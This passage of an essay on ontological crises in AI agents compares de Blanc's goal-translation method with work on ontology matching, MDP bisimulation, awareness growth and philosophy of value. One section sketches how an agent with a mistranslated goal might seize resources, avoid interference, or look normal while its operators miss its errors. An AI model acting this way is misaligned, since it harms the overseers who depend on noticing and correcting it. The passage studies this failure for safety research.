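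His only reference is Hutter's introduction to AIXI. He uses bisimulation and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, both of which came from established fields, without citing any work on either. He also does not discuss whether anyone had studied similar translations before. The paper is therefore very weak evidence that the problem has no academic counterpart.

jimrandomh (2011) shared the paper with the forum in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, and it got two replies. One commenter agreed that the problem was important but thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". The commenter also wondered whether de Blanc took the approach seriously or was using it only to teach. The example of the two builders in the corridor partly supports the objection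 to algorithms, since no algorithm can choose between the builders without more information about what they meant. But working through an algorithm also exposes the ambiguity in a world of five squares, where quantum physics can't be the cause.

The other commenter liked the idea of looking for isomorphisms but found much of the paper unmotivated, and asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The commenter worried that, because the divergence is not symmetrical, an agent using it might change ontologies in erratic ways. De Blanc gives no reason for the choice, though there is a fairly good one. In the corridor every true outcome is certain, so the divergence for each column is the surprise, in bits, of the correct outcome under the translated prediction. The asymmetry suits a comparison between a true distribution and an approximation. The total score is also symmetrical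 between the two ontologies, because it includes predictions in both directions.

*What's the Type of an Ontological Mismatch?* (2025) leaves open whether a measure of the difference between ontologies should be symmetrical, but leans towards an asymmetric measure because one ontology can be strictly finer than another. An agent that moves from a coarse model to a fine one has to divide old categories, which can make its goal ambiguous. An agent that moves from a fine model to a coarse one has to merge categories, and may lose a distinction that its goal depends on.

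*What's a good ontology?* (2015), from the same series as *Extension & Universality*, describes de Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt that left a great deal to do, some of which other people had already done. It also raises the question of when an agent should make a major change of ontology. De Blanc sets this question aside, since his agent already believes the new model when the problem begins. If goals are relative to an ontology, however, the agent has to use its current ontology to judge whether a change is desirable.

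### How much harm a bad translation could do

The consequences of a failed translation depend on what is left of the goal. LessWrong describes a range of outcomes for an artificial general intelligence, the mildest being that it can no longer make sense of the world and poses no threat. It might instead revise its preferences in ways that people may or may not notice in time. The most dangerous outcome is that it keeps acting on its old preferences in circumstances they do not fit, which in the worst case could threaten human existence.

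The safest of these outcomes is that the agent no longer understands the world at all, but this is probably also the least likely, since an agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts better. More plausibly, the agent understands the world well but its goal is scrambled. If its utility now depends on the exact positions of air molecules a year from now, it may have no practical way to influence the result and might do little. It would be unwise to rely on this, because an agent that sees even a tiny chance of influencing its utility has a reason to gather resources and try. Parts of the system that manage memory or write code could also keep running without a sensible goal to direct them.

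A scrambled goal that the agent can achieve is more dangerous, because money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. But such a goal may be strange enough for people to notice. The worst case is probably a goal that survives with substantial errors, since the agent will behave as expected most of the time and its operators will have little reason to look closely. In the corridor, the builder who wanted the agent beside the shelf would often see it there, because the agent keeps returning to the middle square. If the errors are smaller, precautions in the original goal are more likely to survive.

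These grades are informed guesses that assume a capable agent pursuing a single utility function. They do not account for how likely each kind of error is. They do show that danger need not increase with the size of the translation error, so a method that reduces the error without eliminating it could make an agent less safe.

### Can a Bayesian agent have a crisis?

A more fundamental objection is that an agent of the standard kind never changes its ontology. A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis it can consider. Evidence moves probability from some hypotheses to others, but a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If the designers define the utility function over the same states as the prior, every state the agent ever considers has a utility. The agent may become increasingly confused, or it may find a way to explain its observations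 in the old terms, but its goal remains defined in either case. On this view, de Blanc's crisis happens only to an agent that replaces its prior with another, and few people would design an agent that does this.

The formal point is correct. Suppose an agent that is certain the corridor has four squares starts at the left end and moves right three times. It expects to see the right end with probability 1, but it sees neither end. Bayes' rule then requires it to divide by zero, so its beliefs become undefined even though its utilities do not. To avoid this, its designers might have allowed a 10 percent chance that any move fails. The agent would then conclude that one of its moves had failed, and it would draw the same conclusion each time it crossed the corridor without a real failure.

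Suppose its goal is to be in the third square. After two successful moves from the left end, it is 90 percent confident that it has arrived, and it is actually in the middle of the five squares. After one move from the right end, it is certain that it has arrived, but it is actually in the fourth square. Its utility function has stayed the same and well defined throughout, but the place the agent takes for its goal depends on the direction it came from. The ambiguity that de Blanc's method turned into a utility of one half appears here as a systematic mistake about where the agent is.

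A richer prior would not necessarily help. An agent that can think only in terms of classical atoms might explain quantum experiments by supposing that a vast classical machine is computing everything it sees. This hypothesis could predict very well, but the agent's utility function would then refer to the atoms of the imaginary machine, and keeping those at the right temperature would not control the temperature of the room.

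So the objection refutes the claim that every agent with a world-directed goal must eventually face an undefined utility function. The designers still have a problem, because a goal can be well defined and still fail to refer to what they had in mind. De Blanc's own plan for practical use is closer to the Bayesian picture than his story about a sudden discovery suggests. The agent would start with a probability distribution over many ontologies. The programmer would specify utilities for one of them, and a procedure would translate these to all the others before anyone switched the agent on. Such an agent would never have a crisis while running, but only because someone had already solved the translation problem for every ontology in the prior.

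The second part of the objection is harder to answer. De Blanc assumes that programmers write both the first ontology and the utility function by hand. An agent that instead learns its model and its values from experience constantly has to extend those values to unfamiliar situations, and a change of ontology is one more such situation. If the agent had generalised well until then, it would probably continue to. This is plausible for a fifth square in a corridor, but less convincing for a change like the one from classical to quantum physics, where the new states do not resemble any that the agent has practised on. If the objection is right, though, ontological crises are an extreme case of the general problem of extending values to new cases, and the search for an academic counterpart should include fields that study that problem under other names.

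## Ontology mapping and state abstraction in computer science

De Blanc's method finds a map from a new model to an old one and uses it to translate a goal. Computer scientists were building such maps well before his 2011 paper. Knowledge engineers, who organise information so that programs can use it, match the vocabularies of databases and websites. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, work out when two states of a model are equivalent for choosing actions. Both groups have more developed tools than de Blanc's, but they built them for somewhat different problems.

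### Matching two vocabularies

In knowledge engineering, an ontology is a written vocabulary for a subject, with statements that restrict what its terms can mean. Shvaiko and Euzenat (2013), in *Ontology Matching*, give the example of an online retailer that buys a competitor. The buyer's ontology includes the classes Product, Book and Person, and the competitor's includes Monograph and Human. Before merging the two sets of records, the buyer has to work out which terms correspond. Each correspondence consists of a term from each ontology and a relation between them, such as "Book is more general than Monograph", often with a confidence between 0 and 1. A set of correspondences is called an alignment.

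A matcher is a program that proposes an alignment. Most matchers combine evidence such as the spelling of the labels, the position of each term in its hierarchy and the items that each company files under it. Spelling alone is unreliable. Person and Human mean the same thing but are spelled differently, while CHAIR may refer to furniture in one ontology and to the people running a workshop in another (an example from *Ontology change*, Flouris, Manakanatas and colleagues, 2008). Suppose that Book and Monograph score 0.1 for spelling, 0.7 for position and 0.9 for the items filed under them. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the total is 0.68, so a matcher with a threshold of 0.6 would propose a match. It would still have to work out how the two terms are related. If all the monographs are books but some books are not monographs, Book is the more general term. Shvaiko and Euzenat found that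 most of the systems they reviewed looked only for terms that mean the same thing.

People decide whether a match is right. When a company integrates its databases, its staff usually check the proposed alignment before accepting it. Flouris and colleagues doubt that fully automatic methods could ever be enough, and think the realistic aim is software that reduces the human work. The organisers of matching competitions score each program's output against a reference alignment using the F-measure, which combines the share of proposed matches that are correct with the share of correct matches that the program found. In one test, programs match 2,744 classes from mouse anatomy with 3,304 from human anatomy. Pairing identical labels scores 0.76 out of 1, and the best systems from 2007 to 2010 scored about 0.86.

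Most of the useful information in the anatomy test is therefore in the names, but de Blanc's first condition is that his map must not depend on them. If both models in the Darwin letter example had states labelled "genuine" and "forged", a simple matcher would pair them correctly, while his method could swap them. His condition is still reasonable, because a model an agent has learned for itself may have no meaningful labels.

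The two approaches also handle uncertainty differently. When a matcher gives a correspondence a confidence of 0.5, a user can review it and decide whether to accept it. De Blanc's agent converts its uncertainty about the middle square into a utility, although asking the builder what the goal meant would have resolved that uncertainty.

The mathematics is more similar than these differences suggest. Kalfoglou and Schorlemmer (2003), in *Ontology mapping*, write an ontology as a pair (S, A), where S is the vocabulary and A is a set of axioms. A total mapping from O₁ to O₂ is a function f from the terms of one to the terms of the other that preserves the structure of the vocabulary and satisfies

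A₂ ⊨ f(A₁).

This means that whatever satisfies the axioms of O₂ also satisfies the translated axioms of O₁. Such a mapping makes it possible to describe every situation that fits the new ontology in old terms, and so to evaluate an old goal there. Terms are translated from old to new, and situations from new to old. De Blanc's φ works in the same directions but allows probabilities.

A partial mapping covers only some of the old terms. An ontological crisis can therefore be described simply as a case where the goal contains a term that the mapping does not cover, such as "atom" in de Blanc's temperature example.

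Knowledge engineers have also studied how changing an ontology affects the programs that depend on it. Flouris and colleagues include these effects in their definition of ontology change, and warn that even subtle changes can have unforeseeable effects because designers don't know who uses their ontology or why. Suppose the retailer has a program that reorders any Book when fewer than ten copies are left, and it now has to run on the competitor's records, where the nearest class is Monograph. The alignment correctly records that Book is more general than Monograph, but this does not determine whether the program should reorder only Monographs or also cover some other class. To decide, the engineer can ask the managers what the rule was for.

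Another remedy is versioning, which keeps the old ontology available so that dependent programs can switch later or not at all. An agent could similarly keep its old ontology for defining its goal. However, the futures it compares are states of the new model, so it would still need a map from those states to the old ontology to evaluate them.

Ontology matching is thus a partial counterpart of de Blanc's problem. It has a similar formal structure and describes a similar failure, in which a change of vocabulary breaks a program that relied on the old terms. But the engineers want to know which terms correspond, and they leave the program's owner to decide what the program should do. Their main remedy is to ask someone, which would work for an agent's goal only if that person could understand the new model. De Blanc notes that programmers can usually understand an ontology they designed, but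 not necessarily one that an agent has learned.

### Equivalent states in a decision process

Reinforcement learning offers a closer comparison, because its models contain states and actions, as de Blanc's do. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a) for taking the action there. A policy specifies what to do in each state. Its value is the expected total of all future rewards, where a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some γ between 0 and 1. The best value obtainable from a state satisfies the equation

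V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′)], with the sum running over all next states s′.

An MDP often has many more states than the agent needs. Suppose de Blanc's four-square corridor contains a lamp that flickers at random. The full model then has eight states, two for each square, because the lamp can be on or off. If only the right end earns a reward, the agent can ignore the lamp and use four states. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first appeared in 2004) uses bisimulation to make this precise. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states.

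Here the reward determines which distinctions matter. If the designers start rewarding the agent for being in the light, the on and off states are no longer bisimilar, although the corridor and lamp work as before. De Blanc's map does not depend on the goal, so his version is closer to the original bisimulation, which had no rewards and came from concurrency theory, the study of processes that run at the same time.

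Exact bisimulation is too strict to be much use with estimated probabilities. Ferns and colleagues describe a model with four states, one action and no rewards, in which all four states are bisimilar. Once one state has a reward, however small, two others are bisimilar only if they have exactly the same probability of leading to it. To avoid this, they replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states, which is zero for bisimilar states and changes gradually as the rewards and probabilities change.

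The distance combines the difference in immediate reward with the difference in what happens next. The Kantorovich metric measures the second difference. It treats probability like a pile of sand and finds the least work needed to turn one pile into another. Moving sand between similar states takes little work. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, de Blanc's measure of error, ignores how similar the states are. If the probabilities are the same, it gives the same penalty for confusing two states with nearly the same prospects as for confusing two with very different ones.

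Bisimulation also requires the two states to respond in the same way to the same action. A corridor with a reward at the left end is a mirror image of one with a reward at the right end, but an agent has to swap "left" and "right" to see this. Ravindran and Barto's MDP homomorphisms allow such swaps by matching actions as well as states. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden's *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* defines a distance for approximate matches and proves that it bounds the difference between two states' best obtainable values. This bound is tighter than the one from bisimulation metrics. De Blanc leaves open the case of an agent whose motors someone has replaced, which would require matching actions, among other things.

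### Carrying a policy to another model

About a year before de Blanc's paper, Castro and Precup (2010) applied these distances to pairs of models in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*. They computed a policy for a small task, then used the distances between its states and those of a larger task to decide which actions to copy. An agent that has learned to cross a small building could use what it learned in a larger one, if the two are similar enough.

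Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, give a cleaner version of the distance between a state s of one model and a state s′ of another:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [|R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ × W(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a))],

where W is the Kantorovich metric. The distance appears on both sides, because W uses d as the cost of moving probability between states. One can solve the equation by starting with a distance of zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. After n rounds the error is at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the largest difference in reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, fifty rounds bring it down to about 0.05. There are no local optima of the kind that trapped de Blanc's hill-climbing program.

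His two corridors make a convenient test. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it begins at the right end and nothing elsewhere, in both corridors, and γ is 0.9. Working through the equation gives these results:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest old square | Old 1 | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
| Distance | 3.84 | 3.45 | 3.11 | 2.80 | 2.52 |
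| Best value from the new square | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Best value from the nearest old square | 7.29 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The metric matches squares by their distance from the reward, so it matches the middle square to the old second square, because both are two steps from the right end. De Blanc's map, which does not use a reward, divides the middle square between the old second and third squares.

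The distances are also much larger than the differences in value. Both right ends are worth 10, yet the distance between them is 2.52, because the formula takes the maximum over all actions, including bad ones. An agent could walk left to the wall in both corridors, then take just enough steps right to reach the old right end, which would leave it one square short of the new one. Castro and Precup call this pessimism, and developed variants of the metric that reduce it and transfer actions more successfully.

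In Tao and colleagues' formulation, the agent in the new model looks up the corresponding old state and does what the old policy would do there. Their lookup function maps new states to old ones, as φ does. Reinforcement learning researchers were thus using the basic form of de Blanc's construction to transfer a policy, whereas he used it to transfer a utility function.

This matters when the new model offers new opportunities. Suppose the agent discovers a hidden passage along with the fifth square, so that moving left from the left end takes it straight to the right end. The old policy was to go right everywhere, so an agent that copies it will take four steps from the left end to get a reward that is one step away. With γ = 0.9, its value there is 6.56 instead of 9. An agent with a translated utility function would make a new plan and use the passage.

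Transfer researchers can measure this loss, which they call regret, because the new model has its own rewards. Tao and colleagues prove that a copied policy's regret is at most a weighted sum of the distance between the models and the policy's regret in the old one. They point out that Castro and Precup's guarantee was weaker because it reflected the effect of a single copied action, not the long-term result of following the policy. De Blanc offers no guarantee about his translated goal. He could not state one in terms of regret, which is the shortfall from the best result the new rewards allow, because his agent has no rewards in the new model until the translation is complete.

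### Models without a reward

The distance d itself depends on reward, as does the choice of what to transfer. If the reward term is removed from the formula for d, zero is a solution for every pair of states. The repeated calculation starts at zero and stays there, so every new state perfectly matches every old one. For the same reason, all four states in the example from Ferns and colleagues were bisimilar until one of them had a reward.

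De Blanc avoids this by requiring the models to agree about what the agent will observe. The same change works for the bisimulation metric if the reward difference is replaced by 1 when two squares look different to the agent and 0 when they look the same. The middle square of the new corridor is then equally far from the old second and third squares, and farther from the other two. The first two distances must be equal because reflecting both corridors left to right swaps the old second and third squares and leaves the new middle square in place. This result agrees with de Blanc's map but does not require the Kullback-Leibler divergence or random starting values. His technique for finding a map is therefore close to an established one, with observations in place of rewards, so it has a counterpart in computer science by the test of formal structure.

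The metric can't translate the goal without being given the rewards in the new environment. For the two builders who both wrote "stand in the third square", a transfer researcher would first ask for the rewards in the new corridor. The builder with the shelf would put the reward on the middle square, and the builder with the exit would put it on the fourth. With γ = 0.9, the metric would then match the old third square correctly for each builder. But by specifying the rewards, each builder would already have answered de Blanc's question.

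Tao and colleagues describe work on transfer by Phillips, who placed the states of both tasks in one larger model where every state had rewards. De Blanc's merged model would have utilities for only some states, and the transfer methods have no step for extending them to the rest. Transfer methods are designed to avoid relearning how to earn a reward that somebody has already defined, and if a transferred policy performs badly, the agent can keep learning from that reward.

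This work on matching and transfer therefore provides a partial counterpart to the method, but not to the question of what an old goal should mean in a model that has no rewards. That question does not arise because in matching, a person decides what a program is for, and in transfer, the new problem is defined with a reward function. People working under those assumptions would have had little reason to ask de Blanc's question even if it is a good one, so its absence from their work is only weak evidence that the problem is an artifact.

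## Conceptual change and awareness growth in philosophy and psychology

When scientists, children and religious converts change how they understand the world, no one gives them new goals, so they have to work out for themselves which of their old beliefs and concerns still make sense. Several fields study how people do this, but most concentrate on either beliefs or values. De Blanc's problem involves both, because his agent has adopted a new model of the world but has a goal that is defined only in the old one.

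### Terms that split or disappear

Astronomers before Copernicus counted the sun and the moon as planets, but not the earth. Their successors came to classify the earth as a planet, the sun as a star and the moon as a satellite. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn used cases like this to argue that successive theories can be incommensurable, meaning that no shared vocabulary can express the claims of both without loss. A modern historian cannot translate the older term "planet" with a single modern word, because no modern word covers the same objects.

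Paul Thagard's *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992) ranks conceptual changes by severity. Learning of another instance of a familiar concept is a mild change. Moving something to a different branch of a classification, as Copernicus did with the earth, is more serious. The most serious kind replaces the principle behind the classification, as Darwin did when he based biological kinds on common descent. Thagard also wrote a program called ECHO to model why scientists accept a new theory. In its network, hypotheses that together explain some evidence strengthen each other and rival hypotheses weaken each other, until the network settles. It favoured Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion over the older theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. ECHO therefore addresses when to change ontologies, but not what to do with a goal after the change.

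The psychologist Susan Carey found similar changes in children. Some concepts merge, as when children come to see animals and plants as living things. Other concepts split. Many young children have one concept that mixes weight with density, and will say that a small piece of styrofoam weighs nothing. In a 1983 paper, Marianne Wiser and Carey argued that scientists were once in a similar position. Experimenters at a seventeenth-century academy in Florence had a single concept that combined heat with temperature, which Joseph Black separated in the eighteenth century.

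Suppose that someone who doesn't distinguish heat from temperature has always wanted the hotter of any two vessels of water. In a room at 20 degrees Celsius, they can choose between a cup holding a quarter of a litre at 100 degrees and a bath holding 150 litres at 40 degrees. The cup has the higher temperature. But the heat that water gives off as it cools is proportional to its mass times the drop in temperature, so the bath gives off (150 × 20)/(0.25 × 80), or 150 times as much. A person who wanted to sterilise a needle should now ask for the cup, and a person who wanted to keep the room warm overnight should ask for the bath. Before Black separated the two concepts, both could have stated their goal in the same words. This example from the history of physics is ambiguous in the same way as the third square of the corridor.

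Carey and Thagard explain how a concept splits and why people accept the distinction, but they do not address what happens to a goal stated in terms of the old concept. Thagard came closer in later work, where he gave the elements of his networks a positive or negative emotional value that spreads along the links between them, so value could pass from an old concept to a new one. However, he was modelling how emotions influence judgement, which does not determine what the goal should now mean.

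Kuhn discussed goals, though mainly those of research. Eighteenth-century chemists wanted to explain the qualities of substances, and phlogiston helped them do it. They thought metals resemble one another because they all contain phlogiston, while their ores lack it and have much less in common. Lavoisier's theory offered no alternative explanation. According to Kuhn, chemists adjusted their standards, and for much of the nineteenth century they did not fault a theory for leaving such qualities unexplained. They had dropped a goal along with the term they had used to pursue it. They could have kept the goal, because the question of why metals are alike makes sense without phlogiston, and physicists eventually answered it. Kuhn describes this change but gives no rule for deciding which goals to keep.

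Research on conceptual change describes part of the same failure as an ontological crisis, because a change of theory leaves some old terms without an equivalent. It addresses a different question, and its formal models, where it has any, do not map the states of one model to those of another. The remedy also differs. In later essays, Kuhn compared the historian of science to someone who learns a second language and can understand statements that they cannot translate. An agent that was bilingual in this sense would fully understand its old goal, but it would still have to evaluate futures that it can predict only in the new language.

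### Odds that survive a new possibility

Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that nobody has thought of, because that hypothesis has no probability yet. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories, and Clark Glymour described it in 1980, long before de Blanc's paper. Decision theorists now study it as awareness growth, which means coming to consider possibilities that one's earlier beliefs did not include.

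The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. One of their examples is Columbus, who set out to find a sea route to India and could not have included a new continent among the possible results. For illustration, suppose he gave a probability of 0.3 to reaching India, 0.5 to turning back and 0.2 to sinking. He then thinks of an unknown continent and gives it 0.4. The rule requires him to take this 0.4 from the old possibilities in proportion:

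| | India | Turning back | Sinking | New continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | not considered |
| After | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Reaching India is still one and a half times as likely as sinking. The rule gets its name because it runs ordinary Bayesian learning backwards. If Columbus later rules out a new continent, Bayes' rule divides the other three probabilities by 0.6, which returns them to their original values.

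Karni and Vierø construct each state by specifying which consequence every act would have, so two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, including the original four. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8, because each original state splits into two according to the new act's consequence. The rule then preserves the odds between these pairs. Each new state belongs to exactly one old state, so the theory's treatment of new acts contains a map from new states to old ones, like φ but deterministic.

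Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main assumption for new consequences is that discovering new states should not change which of two bets a person prefers if the bets differ only in what they pay in the old states. The theory does not determine the figure of 0.4. They answer that ordinary Bayesianism similarly does not determine the prior.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), argue that the rule fails when a new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This suggestion should make an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, so the odds between two old possibilities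 change.

The same can happen when someone only describes the old possibilities in more detail. A filmgoer thinks that tonight's foreign film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that its language could be simple or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the filmgoer expects simple language, which they associate with thrillers. If simple language has a probability of 0.8, and the film is a thriller with probability 0.7 given simple language and 0.2 given difficult language, the probability of a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The odds of a thriller against a comedy have moved from 1:1 to 3:2.

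A defender of the rule can reply that the filmgoer first became aware of language levels, which did not change the odds, and then learned something separate, which did. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because the supposed second step has no cause of its own. But they accept that the odds should stay fixed if the new possibility is irrelevant to the old ones, as it often will be.

Anna Mahtani's counterexamples raise a different difficulty. In one, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and an observer believes the tails side always shows a lion. The observer therefore gives heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each. The observer then realises the tails side might show Stonehenge instead. The odds between heads and tails should stay at 1:1, but the odds between heads and lion cannot, since the coin may now land tails without showing a lion.

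Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set. He argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second. In the coin example, such a theory would have to settle whether "tails" now covers Stonehenge. This is a small version of the translation problem in an ontological crisis, except that it concerns a belief.

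Steele and Stefánsson's own model is also limited as an account of ontological crises, because the agent never loses a basic proposition when its awareness grows. It adds new ones and may come to understand old ones differently. A chemist who gives up phlogiston would keep the proposition that phlogiston exists and give it a very low probability. This is a reasonable way to treat a belief the chemist now thinks is false, but it does not help someone whose goal was about phlogiston, because phlogiston exists in almost none of the futures they now expect.

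### What a new outcome is worth

Karni and Vierø also assume that discovering a new consequence does not change how a person ranks gambles over the old ones, so the new utility function can agree with the old one on every old consequence. Suppose Columbus gives reaching India a utility of 10, turning back 2, sinking −20 and staying at home 0. Before he thinks of a new continent, the expected utility of the voyage is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, so he is indifferent between sailing and staying. Afterwards the old consequences still contribute 0 and the new one contributes 0.4 times its own utility, so his decision depends entirely on how much he values discovering a continent. Karni and Vierø infer that value from his preferences after his awareness has grown, which assumes that he already has preferences involving the new consequence.

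Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's theorem under changing awareness*, allows both states and outcomes to become finer or more numerous. In his theory, the utilities of unaffected outcomes change affinely, meaning that each old utility u becomes a × u + b, with the same a and b for all these outcomes. Like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, this changes the numbers but preserves the relative sizes of the differences between them. The rule does not cover an outcome that has split in two, so it does not determine the utility of either part. If the hotter vessel of water had utility 10, the utilities of the other outcomes do not determine whether the cup or the bath should now have utility 10.

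The philosopher L. A. Paul asks how anyone can choose rationally among outcomes whose value they cannot yet appreciate. Her main example in *Transformative Experience* (2014) is becoming a parent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people cannot learn from others' testimony what being a parent will be like for them, and parenthood also changes what they care deeply about. Paul concludes that the usual method of comparing expected values fails in such cases.

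Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that the change is radical but think a rational choice is still possible. They treat it as a case where people expect their own awareness to grow, and propose that they defer to a future self who is exactly like them except for being more aware. In the simplest case, where the person is sure to become more aware and nothing else will change, the value of an outcome now is the average of the values the future self might give it:

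v(outcome) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(outcome), with the sum running over all the value functions vᵢ⁺ that the future self might have.

If a prospective parent sees a 0.5 chance of valuing parenthood at 20, a 0.3 chance of valuing it at 5 and a 0.2 chance of valuing it at −10, the value of parenthood to them now is the expected value, 10 + 1.5 − 2 = 9.5. Steele and Stefánsson concede that this principle may rarely apply, because it covers only future values that the person can already consider, and only changes that do not worsen the person's judgement.

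The principle also requires the future self to have some view about the outcome. A parent will have one, because people still have feelings about their lives however much they change. De Blanc's agent has only a utility function that it can no longer apply, so after an ontological crisis it may have no values at all. Work on transformative experience therefore addresses part of the same question, how to value what one could not previously describe, but it describes a different failure, since the parents in Paul's example only lack access to their future values.

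### Concern for people in a world of particles

Wilfrid Sellars discussed a more thorough change of ontology in his essay *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962). He called the refined everyday picture of the world the manifest image. Its basic objects are persons and the things around them, while those of the scientific image are imperceptible entities such as particles. Sellars thought science should settle what exists, but he did not think a description of particles could replace talk of persons, because calling someone a person partly means placing them in a community with shared intentions and obligations, which no description of particles can do. He therefore proposed joining the language of persons to the scientific image without translating it into scientific terms.

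Wei Dai's post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) draws a similar contrast, starting with a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. A prankster replaces the robot's model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function no longer gets the kind of input it needs. Dai thinks people have the same problem in a less obvious form. Their everyday models treat "Self", "Other People" and "Dumb Matter" as basic, and their values apply to these. Particles have no labels showing which person they belong to or how much pain that person is in. People avoid crashing because they keep the old model and use physics only where it improves their predictions.

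Sellars had already drawn most of this contrast. Dai adds that the arrangement may not last. If people one day have many copies of themselves running on different kinds of hardware, or merge into group minds, the everyday model may no longer pick out one thing as the self. More generally, *Ontological Crisis in Humans* considers whether an algorithm might be able to move an agent from any ontology to any other, which would help with many ethical problems at once. It also considers the possibility that no translation is principled enough for people to accept, in which case some of them would have good reason to become nihilists.

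Dai denies that losing faith in God is a severe crisis, because a world of selves, other people and matter is much like the same world with gods in it, whereas the world described by physics is very different from both. A commenter objected that the severity also depends on what the believer cares about. Someone who put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else would suddenly have to make decisions based on considerations that had never mattered to them. The objection is a good one and applies equally to de Blanc's map, which does not depend on the agent's goal.

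Dai's question about selves has an older version in the philosophy of personal identity. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's survival consists only in physical and psychological connections, with no further fact such as a soul. He concluded that identity is not what matters, and that people have less reason than they think for special concern about their own future. In papers from the 1990s, Mark Johnston called this reasoning an argument from below, because it assumes that a fact can matter only if the lower-level facts it consists of matter. But if everything consists of particles, and no movement of a particle matters in itself, the assumption implies that nothing matters, including pain.

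Johnston argued in the opposite direction. Certain lower-level facts matter because they make up the lives of people, and people matter. He thought ordinary concern for oneself and one's friends never depended on a theory of souls, so it can survive even if that theory is false. He did allow that this concern could be extended in strange cases. If a person divided into two people and neither was clearly the original, it could be reasonable to care about both as one cares about oneself. This anticipates at least the simplest of Dai's examples about copies.

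Yudkowsky's proposal in *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, is close to Johnston's. When X turns out to consist of Y, a person should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. The article imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could mourn the loss of "real" heat, or conclude that heat was made of moving particles all along and that they still have it. Yudkowsky admits that consistency does not settle the question, since an agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as coherent as one that cares about moving particles. He appeals instead to the intuitions of people who have not yet decided, most of whom would rather not end up valuing nothing. Johnston's argument is harder for an opponent to resist, because anyone who dismisses warmth as mere particles has to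 dismiss pain for the same reason.

Yudkowsky also considers terms that have no neat equivalent. Suppose people believed that heat is a fluid called caloric, and valued that fluid. After learning that caloric does not exist, they can return to the feeling about warmth that led them to value it, rather than look for the closest thing to it in modern physics, which might be electricity. Similarly, a person who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and who stops believing in God, can return to the moral feelings they had before they adopted that theory.

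This remedy works only for someone who still has the original feeling. Arbital also describes aliens with an inborn sense that right actions are those commanded by an all-knowing Hive Queen. If they find out that she does not know everything, they have no earlier attitude to return to. They might accept commands from a queen who knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. An agent is in the aliens' position if its designers gave it a utility function but no way to find out what they had wanted.

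The default also does not settle what to do about the cup and the bath. Yudkowsky considers people who value both chilli peppers and fireplaces for their "heat", and suggests that by default both would keep their value. This works because peppers and fireplaces are separate objects. But every vessel of water has both a temperature and a quantity of heat. If both properties inherit the value of the old concept, someone still has to decide how many degrees are worth how many joules, and the old concept does not determine the answer.

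Philosophers had therefore asked the main question behind an ontological crisis, which is whether the things people care about keep their value under a new account of what the world is made of. They had also seen how a bad answer leads to nihilism, and Johnston had proposed much the same remedy as Yudkowsky. None of this work gives a procedure for translating a goal from an old model into a new one. Philosophers had less need of one, because people keep their everyday concepts and feelings when they learn physics and can use them to judge whether a proposed translation is right. This work has no counterpart to the case of an agent whose values consist entirely of a function over the states of a model it has given up.

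## Ontology identification: finding a goal's objects in a learned model

In de Blanc's paper, programmers write the agent's first model by hand and define a goal over its states. A modern machine learning system learns its own model from data and stores it as a large set of numbers that nobody designed. Programmers can't directly define a goal about diamonds in terms of this model, because no part of it is labeled "diamond". Ontology identification is the problem of finding the objects a goal is about in a model the agent has learned.

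An ontological crisis happens only when an agent's model changes, but ontology identification can be a problem even if the model is accurate and never changes. The two problems are closely connected, because anyone with a reliable program for finding diamonds in a learned model could run it again after each change.

### Scoring an agent by what it makes

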